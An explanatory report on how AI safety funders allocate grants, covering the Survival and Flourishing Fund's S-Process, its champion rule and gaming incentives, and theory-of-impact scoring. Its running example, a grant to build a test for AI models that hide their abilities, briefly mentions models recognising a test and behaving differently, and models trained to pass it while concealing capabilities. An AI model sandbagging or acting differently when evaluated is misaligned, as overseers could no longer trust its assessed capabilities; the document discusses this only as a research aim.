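The software does all of this automatically, in four steps:

1. It takes the amount that each recommender can direct, which depends on the funder's trust in her.
2. For the first recommender, it finds the value of the next dollar to every applicant on her curves, counting what the applicant has already received from all the recommenders.
3. It moves a small sum from her share to the applicant with the highest value. In 2021 the sum was $1,000.
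4. It does the same for the next recommender with the updated totals, and continues around the group until all the shares are spent.

Suppose three recommenders, A, B and C, direct $100,000 each. All three value the next dollar to either of two organizations, M and N, at 6 − 0.02x, where x is the amount the organization has already received, in thousands of dollars. A values the next dollar to a third organization, D, at 10 − 0.05x, while B and C value it at zero.

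A's first $1,000 goes to D, because 10 is more than 6. B's and C's money goes to M and N. The table shows how the turns continue.

| Spent by each recommender | Received by D | Received by M and N, each | Next dollar to D (A's curve) | Next dollar to M or N (everyone's curve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | 10 | 6 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 7.5 | 5 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 5 | 4 |

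D stays highest on A's curves until A's money runs out, so she gives nothing to M or N. Each organization receives $100,000, even though two of the three recommenders saw no value in D.

The result depends partly on the recommenders taking turns. If A had to spend all her money before the others started, D's value would fall to 6 once it had $80,000, the same as M and N, which nobody would have funded yet. She would spread her last $20,000 over all three, and D would end up with about $83,000. When they take turns, B and C are already funding M and N, so A's next dollar does less good there and she gives it to D. Taking turns therefore pushes each recommender toward the projects that only she likes.

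### What averaging the curves would do

A funder could instead pool the $300,000 and follow the average of the three curves. D's average starts at only 3.33 points, because it includes two zeros, while M and N still start at 6. Most of the money therefore goes to M and N before D gets anything. When the money runs out, D has $12,500, M and N have $143,750 each, and the next dollar to any of the three is worth 3.125 points.

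Now suppose B and C think D is harmful and value every dollar to it at −5 points. D's average starts at zero and falls from there, so D gets nothing from the pool. Under turn-taking, D still gets $100,000 because B's and C's curves don't affect how A's share is spent.

| Method | D | M and N, each |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Averaging | $12,500 | $143,750 |
| Turn-taking, with D at −5 for B and C | $100,000 | $100,000 |
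| Averaging, with D at −5 for B and C | $0 | $150,000 |

Averaging requires the recommenders' points to mean the same thing, and they don't, so it is less safe than it looks here. If A doubled all her numbers, turn-taking would give the same grants, because it compares her curves only with each other. Averaging would raise D's grant from $12,500 to about $57,000. Under averaging, a recommender could get more of what she wants just by using bigger numbers, and one who happened to use small numbers would lose out without knowing it.

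Weighting the curves can correct for this. SFF also runs a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves, weighted so that each person has equal influence. But someone has to decide what equal influence means, and turn-taking among the human recommenders avoids that question.

### How the funder divides the money

The funder also draws curves, but for recommenders instead of applicants. Each curve shows how much the funder values letting a recommender direct the next dollar, given how much that recommender already directs. On *Lightcone Commons*, funders rank evaluators the way evaluators rank projects.

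Suppose the funder in the example would rather keep a dollar than spend it on anything worth less than 5 points. The funder values the next dollar B directs at 10 − 0.05y points, where y is the amount B already directs in thousands of dollars, and draws the same curve for C. Both curves fall to 5 points at $100,000. If the funder trusts A less and draws her curve at 7.5 − 0.05y, it falls to 5 points at $50,000. All $50,000 goes to D, because D is still A's first choice. M and N still get $100,000 each from B and C.

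In the second half of 2021, the recommender with the most money to direct had only about twice as much as the one with the least, not counting money saved for later rounds.

The funder can still override the result, as Tallinn did with a grant to MIT in 2023. The process recommended $223,000 for the physicist Max Tegmark's group there, but Tallinn had already given the group $1 million.

The totals by track suggest how much the division of money can matter. The table combines the Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures for 2024 and 2025, in millions of dollars, and leaves out the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The averages per recommender are each track's total divided by its number of recommenders, and the actual shares within a track aren't public.

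| Track | Recommenders | Expected, 2024 | Directed, 2024 | Expected, 2025 | Directed, 2025 | Average per recommender, 2024 | Average per recommender, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | 3–10 | 11.78 | 6–12 | 14.97 | 1.96 | 2.50 |
| Freedom | 3 | 1–3 | 3.29 | 2–4 | 13.99 | 1.10 | 4.66 |
| Fairness | 3 | 1–3 | 2.26 | 2–4 | 1.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In 2025 the three Freedom Track recommenders directed almost as much as the six on the Main Track, and nearly eight times as much as the three on the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track exceeded its estimate partly because the whole round was larger than expected. If all twelve recommenders had directed equal amounts, the track would have received about $7.7 million, already well above the estimate. It received $6.3 million more than that.

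SFF didn't explain the difference. The loose boundaries between tracks affected which applications these three people funded, not how much money they had. Most likely, Tallinn put a high value on the judgment of one or more of them, though he may also have moved money in his final adjustments. The year before, when the Freedom Track included at least two of the same people, its average recommender directed about half as much as the average Main Track recommender. So Tallinn may have come to trust those people more, or the anonymous third member may have directed most of the money.

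An applicant's grant depended heavily on which recommenders it persuaded. Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, an AI safety research group, was recommended for $1.014 million, nearly all of it as a Matching Pledge. The Freedom Track accounted for $1.002 million of this and the Main Track for $12,000. If the Freedom recommenders had been held to $4 million, the top of their estimate, the group would probably have received much less.

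The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* explains that the Main Track has a larger estimated budget because it covers many values, including fairness and freedom. After 2025, an applicant should probably read each track's estimate as a guess about how much Tallinn will trust people he hasn't yet heard from in that round.

### One supporter is enough

Under a champion rule, one evaluator's strong support is enough to fund a project. Turn-taking works this way, as D's $100,000 shows. SFF has therefore warned since 2019 that its lists don't especially represent the group's "average" opinion. An organization's presence on the list doesn't mean that most recommenders thought it was good, or even that most looked at it closely.

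How excited the supporter has to be depends on how much money she directs. In the example, A's last dollar is worth 5 points to her, while B's and C's are worth 4 points to them. A fourth organization whose first dollar was worth 4.5 points to one recommender and nothing to the others would get money if that recommender were B, but not if she were A. A recommender with a very large share can fund organizations far down her list, so her mild support may be worth more than the strong support of a colleague who directs little.

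The same applies when a round has more money than good projects. One recommender from 2021 thought that an applicant mostly had to convince somebody that funding it was better than saving the money, and that any of the recommenders, deciding alone, would have returned a substantial part of the full budget. In 2026 Mowshowitz found much better opportunities and would have been happy to direct vastly more money. Although the 2026 round was far larger, an applicant with only lukewarm support may have found it harder to get a grant.

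Some 2025 recommendations came entirely from one track. SecureBio, which works on biosecurity, got its $754,000 from the Main Track. The Future Society's $336,000 came from the Freedom Track, and the AI & Democracy Foundation's $195,000 from the Fairness Track. These seem to result from the champion rule, but each track has several recommenders, so the public figures can't show whether any of the three organizations had only one supporter.

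### From a veto to asterisks

The first S-Process round had a weak veto. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), any of the six recommenders could block the group's official endorsement of a grant. This would remove the grant from the public list, but the funder could still make it. SFF said it would still show all of its own grants on its home page, but not as S-Process grants. It made no such promise about Tallinn's grants, so a veto might have hidden one of them from the public.

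A similar rule still applied when the second round of 2021 began, but the recommenders unanimously gave it up before the round ended. They wanted the list to be complete, and some worried that if they could veto a grant and didn't, people would take it as approval. I think this was the right decision, because a veto that hides a grant without stopping it is not much use to anyone outside the process.

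By the second half of 2023 SFF was using asterisks instead. An asterisk means that a recommender wants to disendorse a recommendation publicly, and two asterisks mean that at least two do. The money doesn't change. There were no asterisks in that round, and only three of the roughly 170 recommendations in 2024 and 2025 had any:

| Year | Organization | Asterisks | Recommendation | Source of the recommendation |
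|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Charter Cities Institute | 2 | $119,000 | Freedom Track |
| 2025 | Ovelle Bio | 2 | $667,000 | Main Track and Synthetic Mean Recommender |
| 2025 | Zig Zag Technology | 1 | $30,000 | Freedom Track |

Recommenders may have disagreed about the other grants too. A recommender might think a grant is a waste of money but not want to say so publicly, particularly about people she will meet again. The asterisks come without names or reasons, so other donors can tell that somebody objected, but not whether the objection was to the project's ethics, its leaders or something else.

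Averaging would not necessarily have kept out the disputed grants. Ovelle Bio did fairly well on the averaged curves, receiving $108,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, even though at least two people publicly rejected it.

### Can one mistaken enthusiast fund something harmful?

One objection to a champion rule is that it lets the most mistaken person decide. Philosophers call a general version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse." If several people can each take an action alone, the action happens when the most optimistic of them favors it, even if all the others correctly think it is harmful.

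Suppose each of twelve recommenders has a 5% chance of mistaking a certain harmful project for an excellent one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them will support it is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The chance that a majority will is practically zero.

The same arithmetic is also the best argument for the rule. If each of the twelve recommenders has only a 20% chance of appreciating an excellent but odd project, at least one will support it 93% of the time, but a majority will support it only about 0.4% of the time. A funder who wants such projects has to accept some risk of funding the first kind, unless there is another way to tell the two apart.

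Discussion is one way. If B knows something damaging about D, she can tell A, who may then lower her curve. This stopped some grants in 2021. But A has to be willing to listen, and B needs the time to look into D and the ability to explain her concerns. One recommender that year was frustrated that he couldn't get many of his concerns across to the others.

Another reply is that the funder can withhold trust from A, even within the same round, after hearing the arguments. This works well against someone whose judgment is generally bad, but poorly against someone with good judgment who is wrong about one organization, because a smaller share cuts her lowest priorities first. When the funder halved A's money in the example, D still got all of it. To keep D below $10,000, the funder would have to leave A with less than $10,000 to direct, and would lose nearly all her other advice.

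The funder's final adjustment is a better tool for this, since it can remove D and leave the rest of A's grants alone. But the funder has to know that D is a problem. The software didn't help much with this in 2021, when the process hardly distinguished between a recommender who thought a project was useless and one who thought it was harmful. One recommender suggested allowing negative values and making them highly visible, so that others could decide what to do about them. This seems like a good idea, because it would give the funder a list of grants to check without giving every recommender a veto.

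The 2021 recommenders also had an "ultimatum" for extreme cases. One of them believed somebody would have used it if a particular organization had been about to get money, but this didn't happen, and he wasn't sure whether the ultimatum would have worked.

If D is merely useless, the funder loses $100,000, and a portfolio with many unusual projects will include some losses like that. If D could help someone build a dangerous AI system or a pathogen, the damage could be far greater than the grant. I think a funder can reasonably let one enthusiast decide in the first case but should want a second opinion in the second. SFF's formula doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so the recommenders have to show restraint or Tallinn has to make the distinction himself.

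### Leaving a shared favorite to someone else

Under turn-taking, a recommender can gain by giving in to the temptation to let a colleague pay for a shared favorite.

Suppose there are now only two recommenders, A and B, with $100,000 each. Both value the next dollar to organization P at 10 − 0.04x. A also values Q at 8 − 0.04x, and B values R on the same curve. Neither sees any value in the other's second choice. The table shows what happens if A enters a false curve for P. The last two columns are in thousands of points and are calculated from the recommenders' true curves.

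| Curves entered for P | P gets | Q gets | R gets | Total value to A | Total value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| A enters 8 − 0.04x | $83,000 | $83,000 | $33,000 | 1,222 | 939 |
| A enters zero | $75,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 1,238 | 825 |
| Both enter zero | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 600 | 600 |

If A pretends that P is worthless, A gains about 8% and B loses 28%. If both pretend, P gets nothing and each ends up with about half of what they would have had if both had been honest. But once A has committed to rating P at zero, B does better by funding P than by also rating it at zero. The advantage therefore goes to whoever can hold out longer, and recommenders can keep changing their curves until late in the last meeting.

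A also takes $25,000 away from R, which she might count as a further benefit if she thinks R is harmful. In 2021, when recommenders shared a favorite, which of them funded it often determined whose other priorities got money.

Mowshowitz thinks people can't game the process without being obvious, which defeats the purpose of gaming it. He also says SFF is unusually good at getting everyone to agree not to try, and at shutting out those who do. A recommender caught gaming the process in 2021 could have expected to direct much less money and not to be invited back.

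I'm less sure that gaming would always be obvious. It would be obvious in the third row of the table if A had praised P in the discussion and then entered zero. In the second row, she only lowers the value of P's first dollar from 10 points to 8, and she still gets over four-fifths of the possible gain. A two-point difference is well within the range of honest disagreement, and she might even persuade herself that 8 is her real view. The protection here comes mainly from the recommenders' honesty and their wish to be asked again. A funder who used the S-Process with strangers, or with representatives of competing organizations, couldn't count on either.

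One suggestion from 2021 was to first fund any organization that most recommenders would fund if each controlled the whole budget. P would then get its money before anyone could hold out. But somebody would have to decide how much P should get, and a recommender who wanted to avoid paying could still hide her support.

*Lightcone Commons* has a different rule for projects that several evaluators want to fund. They split the cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the largest amount they all want to give. In its example, one evaluator wants to give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second evaluator pays the other $50,000 alone. If the first has a budget of $3 million and the second $1 million, the first pays $75,000 of the shared part and the second $25,000, so each pays $75,000 in total.

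The rule can change which projects get money, as well as who pays. Take A, B and C again, with $100,000 each and their original curves for D, M and N. If each follows her own order as though she were the only funder, and the platform then splits the costs, D gets $87,500 and M and N get $106,250 each. A can no longer leave M and N entirely to the others, because she reaches them in her own order after putting $80,000 into D. The champion rule still holds, but D, A's favorite, gets a little less than under turn-taking.

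This is my reading of the rule as Habryka states it. Mowshowitz, an evaluator on the platform, describes it as turn-taking, and Habryka tells former SFF recommenders that the basic process is the same. The difference would cost D $12,500 in this case.

Splitting the cost also reduces what an evaluator gains by shading a curve. If A lowers P's first dollar from 10 points to 8 under this rule, she gains about 43,000 points instead of 72,000. Splitting makes no difference if she leaves P out completely, because then she has nothing to split. But evaluators can see one another's funding orders by default, so B could ask why P was missing from A's.

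## Scoring an applicant's stated path to impact

An S-Process recommender can fund an applicant without convincing anyone else that the project will work. A theory-of-impact reviewer has to explain how it would work, usually to colleagues who can disagree. Done in full, her review has five steps:

1. She gets the applicant to set out every link between the grant and the result the funder wants.
2. She writes down what each link assumes.
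3. She judges how likely each link is to hold if all the earlier ones have held.
4. She combines these judgments into one view of the plan.
5. She compares the expected benefit with the cost, and with what would probably happen without the grant.

Take the four researchers who want $400,000 to build a test for AI models that hide their abilities. Their plan has five links.

| Link | What it assumes | What would make it more believable |
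|---|---|---|
| The team builds the test | Four people have the skills, and $400,000 is enough | Earlier tests by the same people |
| The test works on new models | A model can't recognize the test and behave differently | Trials on models trained to hide an ability |
| Developers or government institutes run it before release | Somebody will accept a possible delay | A written promise from a developer |
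| Developers hold back a model that fails | Competition doesn't push them to release it anyway | A published company policy or a legal duty |
| Holding the model back prevents serious harm | The hidden ability is dangerous, and no rival releases a similar model | A realistic account of how the harm would happen |

### What funders ask for

AI safety funders ask for most of these ingredients but generally let reviewers judge how to combine them. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work, which closed in January 2026, puts the theory of change first among its criteria. Reviewers ask whether the project has a plausible strategy for making an AI catastrophe less likely or less severe, and whether that strategy justifies the proposed activities. An applicant can easily pass on strategy and fail on activities, for example by explaining why governments need better advice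 but requesting money for a conference that officials won't attend.

The other criteria are track record, strategic judgment, project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Applicants first wrote a short expression of interest, which Coefficient Giving suggested should take no more than an hour. Its staff assessed these mainly on theory of change, track record and the applicant's judgment. Applicants who passed this stage spent another two to six hours on a full proposal, and staff then looked more closely at everything, including risks and cost. Coefficient Giving describes its evaluation as holistic, so a strong track record can presumably make up for some gaps in the plan.

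In its call for technical AI safety research, Coefficient Giving supplies part of the chain by describing its threat models (ways AI could cause harm) and explaining why it chose particular research directions. If it has already decided that tests for hidden abilities matter, the four researchers mostly have to show that they can build a good one. This saves applicants from each writing an essay on AI risk. But if the funder is wrong about one of the later links, the mistake affects every grant in that research area.

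At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a principal investigator writes an assessment of the application and scores it from −5 to +5, according to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*. Other fund managers can read the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. The managers score the application as a whole rather than each link in its path to impact. They prefer a clear theory of change but will fund a vaguer case if they think the project is good enough.

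Averaging the scores makes a big difference when the managers disagree. If three of them give an application +5, +5 and −3, the average is 2.3 and the applicant gets nothing. In the S-Process, the two managers who gave it +5 could have funded it from their own shares.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made many small AI safety grants, also scored applications, with a threshold of 2.5. In August 2026 its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were closing it. They plan to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, mainly through Lightcone Commons. With the applicants' agreement, they have moved almost all of their applications there. So some people who applied to a fund with a shared threshold will now be assessed by evaluators who can each back their own favorites.

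Funders differ in how precise a path they expect. *Coefficient Giving RFP* (Mousa, 2026) calls for work on global health in a world transformed by AI. It warns that the funder is unlikely to support research "without a clear path to impact." Its example is a study very likely to inform a particular decision where the wrong choice would do significant harm. Applicants don't have to put numbers on any of this. The call excludes work on catastrophic risk, so it is only indirect evidence of what Coefficient Giving wants from AI safety applicants.

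Some funders are more direct about cost. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* sets no fixed upper limit on requests, but the foundation regularly rejects proposals that cost too much for their expected impact.

### Multiplying the links

Suppose a reviewer gives each of the five links in the hidden-abilities plan a 0.8 chance of holding. The whole plan then has a 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, chance of succeeding. A colleague who gives each link a 0.6 chance gets 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. The first reviewer thinks the plan is about four times as likely to succeed as the second does, but they might not notice the disagreement if they discussed the links one at a time, because both think each link will probably hold.

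For a $400,000 grant, the more optimistic reviewer expects to pay about $1.2 million per success, and her colleague expects to pay about $5.1 million. If their fund would pay up to $3 million for a success, she should approve the grant and he should reject it.

The gap grows with the number of links. The same two reviewers would differ by a factor of 2.4 on a plan with three links and by a factor of 18 on a plan with ten. On a long chain, a reviewer's estimate may depend more on their general optimism than on anything particular to the applicant.

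The score also depends on how finely the applicant divides the plan. If the researchers split each of their five links in two, a reviewer who habitually gives each link 0.8 will arrive at 0.11 instead of 0.33 for the same project. To be consistent, she would have to raise each half-link to about 0.89. Otherwise, her scoring penalizes the researchers for being thorough and favors an applicant who skips the awkward steps.

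A reviewer might avoid multiplying and average the links, as a teacher would average marks. The table compares three plans with five links each.

| Chance of each link holding | Average | Weakest link | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all five | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 for all five | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 for four, 0.1 for one | 0.74 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

Averaging the links' probabilities scores the plan with one nearly hopeless link well above the plan with 0.6 for all five links, even though the first plan is slightly less likely to succeed. If every link is necessary, four strong links can't make up for a weak fifth, so multiplying the probabilities is the right choice.

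### Routes the applicant left out

The product gives the chance that the stated plan works, which may be much lower than the chance that the project does some good. Perhaps no developer ever runs the test, but a government institute hires two of the researchers and they use what they learned to build a better one. Suppose this second route has a 0.2 chance of achieving the same benefit, independently of the stated plan. The chance that at least one route works is

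1 − (1 − chance of the stated route) × (1 − 0.2)

Including the second route raises one reviewer's estimate from 0.33 to 0.46 and more than triples her colleague's, from 0.08 to 0.26. Their estimates now differ by a factor of 1.8 instead of 4.2. A reviewer who scores only what the applicant wrote down would miss this increase, and the error is largest for projects whose stated plan looks weak.

The size of the second route's benefit also matters. If that route would achieve only a tenth as much as the stated plan, it adds roughly 0.02 successes to each reviewer's expected value, which raises his by about a quarter and hers hardly at all.

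A project can also cause harm by a route the application doesn't state. Publishing the test might help somebody train a model to pass it while hiding its abilities. If there is a 5% chance of harm as large as the hoped-for benefit, the optimist's expected value falls from 0.33 to 0.28 successes and her colleague's falls from 0.08 to 0.03, so their estimates now differ by roughly a factor of ten.

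Applicants have little reason to volunteer ways their project could cause harm, so some funders look for them. Coefficient Giving checks whether an applicant has identified the main ways the project could fail or backfire, rather than every imaginable one. The ARM Fund tries to screen out grants with too high a chance of serious harm. It worries most about work that would speed up AI progress or make dangerous AI look safe.

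### Links that depend on each other

Multiplying the links' probabilities gives the right answer only if the reviewer judges each link assuming the earlier ones have held. If she judges them in isolation, her estimate can be too high or too low.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a law on testing AI models. With the law, developers are 90% likely to run the test and, separately, 90% likely to hold back a model that fails. Without it, each chance is 30%. Each link therefore has a 60% chance of holding overall. Because both links are more likely to hold if there is a law, the chance of both holding is 45% (half of 81% plus half of 9%), higher than the 36% that comes from multiplying 60% by 60%. If developers are running the test, there is probably a law, so the reviewer should raise the chance of the second link from 60% to 75%.

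Success at one link can also make success at another less likely. For example, developers may be more willing to run a test that never catches anything. Suppose a test has a 0.6 chance of working, and the chance that developers run it is 0.4 if it works and 0.9 if it doesn't. The overall chance that they run it is then also 0.6. A reviewer who multiplies the two 0.6 figures gets 0.36, but the chance that the test works and developers run it is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24.

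A single number for the whole plan hides these mistakes, so a reviewer who reports 0.08 should also give her reasons for each link. Even then, the figure is too sensitive to small changes to justify ranking a plan at 0.08 above one at 0.07.

### What a written chain is good for

The chain can be useful even if nobody trusts the product, because it can show where reviewers disagree. If two reviewers find that they differ on the hidden-abilities test mainly over whether developers will run it, they can ask a developer, which is probably a better use of an hour than rereading the proposal.

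Applicants can also answer a criticism if it is specific enough. At Coefficient Giving, an applicant whose full proposal leads to a grant investigation can clarify and change the plan in discussion with the investigator. But it usually doesn't give feedback on expressions of interest, so applicants rejected at that stage don't get the same chance.

The 2021 dispute over an SFF applicant's calculation shows how others can check an explicit claim. The applicant, ALLFED, works on feeding people after disasters such as a nuclear war, and the dispute concerned its calculation of the annual chance of such a war. Critics thought ALLFED had averaged a range of estimates without allowing for all the years without a nuclear war, which should count against the higher estimates. ALLFED later replied that the study it relied on had already made this adjustment, so making it again would count the same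 evidence twice. People could check this against an equation in the study, but ALLFED's reply appeared after the recommenders had decided. One recommender redid the calculation and still found plenty of impact.

A chain also produces predictions that the funder can check before giving more money. The four researchers might predict, for example, that at least one developer will have run their test within 18 months. Coefficient Giving typically starts with a grant for one or two years and considers renewal when it has more evidence, which is a natural time to check such predictions. One failed prediction is weak evidence about the reviewer's judgment, since a link she rated at 0.8 should fail one time in five. But if only twenty of the fifty links she rated at 0.8 held, her colleagues have good reason to discount her next 0.8.

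Written reasons make reviewers easier to hold to account, at least within the fund. An ARM Fund investigator has to show an assessment to the other managers before they score the application. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, promises that the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will be more open, and plans to publish quarterly reports explaining why the new fund made some of its grants. The first should appear before the end of 2026, so there is no record to judge yet. Explanations of successful applications also won't help donors spot good projects that the fund turned down.

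### Fluent plans and open-ended research

A reviewer may find a plan convincing because it is well written. In a comment on Mousa's call, David Reinstein asked how much of the decision would rest on the 2,000 characters of the initial application, and how much of the case for credibility and theory of change had to fit into them. In so little space, an applicant who knows what the funder likes to read has a considerable advantage over one who knows the subject better but has never applied for a grant.

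Detail can also mislead. "Our report will persuade the minister's adviser in March" sounds more like a plan than "our report will influence policy," but it is less likely to come true because it is only one of the ways the report could influence policy. A reviewer should welcome the detail because she can check it, but still give that route a lower probability than the general claim.

Funders know about this problem. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that build up the effective altruism movement, tells applicants to concentrate on their arguments instead of polishing the text, and to be honest about weaknesses instead of "selling" the proposal. But Barnes's advice to the fund's applicants also lists an unclear theory of change as a mistake, so an applicant who follows all of this will probably still spend time making the theory of change read well.

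Exploratory research poses a different problem, because a researcher who doesn't know what she will find can't say who will use it. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving asks whether any of the most plausible findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. This is a reasonable partial answer, since she only has to show that some likely result would matter. Mousa goes a little further and is more interested in getting people to work on the important problems than in funding projects specified in advance. That is hard to reconcile with asking for a clear path to impact, and an applicant with good people but no settled project could fairly wonder which would count for more.

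The LTFF's grant for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety is a good example of one a strict reviewer might reject. At the time, other funders were skeptical of technical communication outside academic papers and dense blog posts, and it was hard to show that watching a video would lead to less risk. According to the ARM Fund, whose team made the grant at the LTFF, it was made partly to find out whether such videos could work. The ARM Fund now counts it among its better grants and credits Miles with reaching hundreds of thousands of new people. This is the fund's assessment of its own grant, and reaching an audience is still several steps from making an AI system safer, but the grant did show that such videos could reach many people.

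People who share a goal can still disagree about how much of the path to it an applicant should be able to describe. Longview, which advises large donors, has a fund for work on digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems have experiences of their own. In a discussion of Longview's funds, one critic objected that this one would pay for "unfocused field-building" instead of "backchaining," working backward from the long-run outcome. The fund's manager replied that he shared the goal but thought broad research and field-building were among the best ways to reach it. The critic doubted that anyone could later steer the new recruits toward the questions that mattered most.

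The two of them disagreed about one link in the chain and found it within a few messages, which is a point in the method's favor. But when another participant asked what people should be doing now instead, the critic wasn't sure. A reviewer who demands a complete chain in a field where nobody can yet supply one would fund nothing until somebody else had done the early work.

Long shots are less of a problem if the reviewer takes the last step of weighing the chance of success against its value. If a success is worth $10 million, the doubtful reviewer's 0.08 chance of success makes the hidden-abilities project worth about $780,000, nearly twice its cost. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to return little or nothing and a few large successes to justify the rest. A reviewer who rejected projects just because their chance of success was low would turn down nearly everything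 such a fund exists to support.

### SFF's own plan for impact

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* requires applicants to explain, in a field called "Plan for impact," how they will improve humanity's long-term prospects over the next few years and how the money fits into that plan. The field asks for one to three sentences. The later *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, which SFF has since replaced, uses the same wording. Answers are limited to 1,000 characters, and SFF accepts a very short one if it makes sense. Applicants also attach a longer document about their history and how their plans relate to SFF's mission.

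Much of the rolling application is about money. SFF asks for a budget, the cash already available, the smallest grant worth considering and what would change if the applicant got half of its request. It also asks which funders have said no, why the applicant thinks they did, and whether any former supporters are conspicuously absent. A recommender needs these answers to draw a curve, but many of them would be little use to someone judging only whether the plan could work. SFF encourages applicants to give percentages for how likely they are to spend the money as planned, but not for how likely the work is to succeed.

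In 2021, a good impact story seems to have helped applicants. One recommender from the second half of that year published a list of ten things that would get an applicant more money, though he made clear that they weren't what he wanted applicants to do. The first three were to apply at all, ask for a lot and have a credible case for spending it. The applicant should also have a "legible" impact story, one that recommenders could easily recognize and fit into an existing cause. The applicant should look competent and committed to that cause, and know insiders, but not so well that they would have to recuse themselves. Finally, the applicant should avoid obvious risks of harm, avoid associations that made people uncomfortable and not be caught lying.

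The stories didn't have to be very good. In his account, a group could pass by promising policy papers that explained why safe AI costs more than unsafe AI, or by claiming it would gain influence. A careful reviewer would have asked who would read the papers and what those readers would do differently. Money was plentiful that year, so recommenders used the story mainly to filter out applicants, and a group they trusted could be fairly vague. He also worried that the preference for small, concrete achievements worked against ambitious projects that would probably fail but were worth trying. This is one person's view of one round, but it suggests that SFF can reward fluent stories and penalize exploratory work too.

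SFF gives a recommender more freedom to support applicants whose stated path to impact she doubts. Suppose she thinks the four researchers have only a 5% chance of persuading any developer to run their test. She can still draw them a high curve because she thinks they will find something better to do if the plan fails. An ARM Fund manager could give the application +5 for the same reason, but the other managers' low scores could stop the grant. At SFF, the other recommenders can only try to change her mind.

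This freedom helps an applicant who has a good idea but explains it poorly, or who has a good team but no settled idea. But a rejected applicant can't tell whether the recommenders doubted a particular link, disliked the team or never got past the first page. SFF's rolling application requires applicants to let SFF publish recommenders' anonymized numbers, while permission to publish the written evaluations is optional. From the numbers, an applicant might learn that a recommender valued the project's first dollar at 2 points instead of 8, but not what to fix. A recommender from a later round advised people with an unusual theory of impact to apply anyway, but not to count on the theory persuading anyone.

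## Evidence on which projects each method selects

Theory-of-impact review and the S-Process address different questions. Theory-of-impact review concerns whether an evaluator should judge a project part by part or form one opinion of the whole. The S-Process concerns whether a funder should average evaluators' opinions when they disagree or let one evaluator decide. A funder can therefore combine the two methods, and at least one government agency does something close to that.

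| | The average decides | One person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| One opinion of the whole | ARM Fund | S-Process |
| Separate judgments of the parts | A panel that adds up scores for each criterion | ARPA-E |

ARPA-E funds energy research for the US government. Outside reviewers score each proposal on its likely impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan, and then a single program director picks the projects. SFF could similarly ask recommenders to write down a probability for each link in an applicant's plan before drawing that applicant's curve. The main drawback would be the time required. Judging five links in each of 50 proposals, at ten minutes per link, would take a recommender about 42 hours. This step might make sense only for applicants who could get a large grant.

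### Judging the parts or the whole

In *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (2006), Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes say that the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, once refused to have reviewers rate proposals part by part because nobody had tested such ratings on scientific material. Arkes and his colleagues then ran two studies in which people rated presentations at scientific conventions. A presentation is only a partial stand-in for a proposal, because raters can see the whole presentation, while a grant reviewer has to guess about work that nobody has done yet.

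In later experiments, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, also looked at whether people like judging things in parts. This matters because a reviewer who dislikes a scoring sheet can make up her mind first and then fill in scores to match. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a procedure that makes this harder, in which evaluators choose the parts in advance, judge each one on its own evidence and form an overall opinion only at the end. The idea comes from structured job interviews, so the case for using it on grants rests mostly on analogy.

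Separate scores also let a funder check later which ones predicted outcomes. Jang and Kaplan did this in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (2025), using over 8,000 potential deals at one venture capital firm, which judged startups on their team, market, product and prospects for a profitable exit. Team scores predicted whether a startup got its initial funding, but market and product scores better explained larger financings and long-term success.

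If AI safety is similar, a recommender who draws a high curve mainly because she admires the people may be giving them too much weight. SFF can't check this from the curve, which combines her judgments of the team and the idea. ARPA-E kept reviewers' scores for each separately, which made the check possible. Its directors' choices followed the scores for merit and impact but had little or no relationship to the scores for qualifications and management.

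### How far reviewers agree

Averaging is most useful when individual opinions are unreliable, and in grant review they often are. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) describes a close copy of NIH's procedure in which 43 reviewers assessed the same group of 25 applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. So two reviewers could agree on every part of an assessment and still give different totals, unless the funder also fixed the rule for adding the parts up.

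NIH had funded all of these applications, some right away and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers may still be able to recognize bad applications even if they can't tell good ones from excellent ones.

Reviewers agree more when they assess a wider range of applications. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reported reliability coefficient, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications, averaged between 0.50 and 0.65 depending on the funder. This is still below the usual standard of 0.75.

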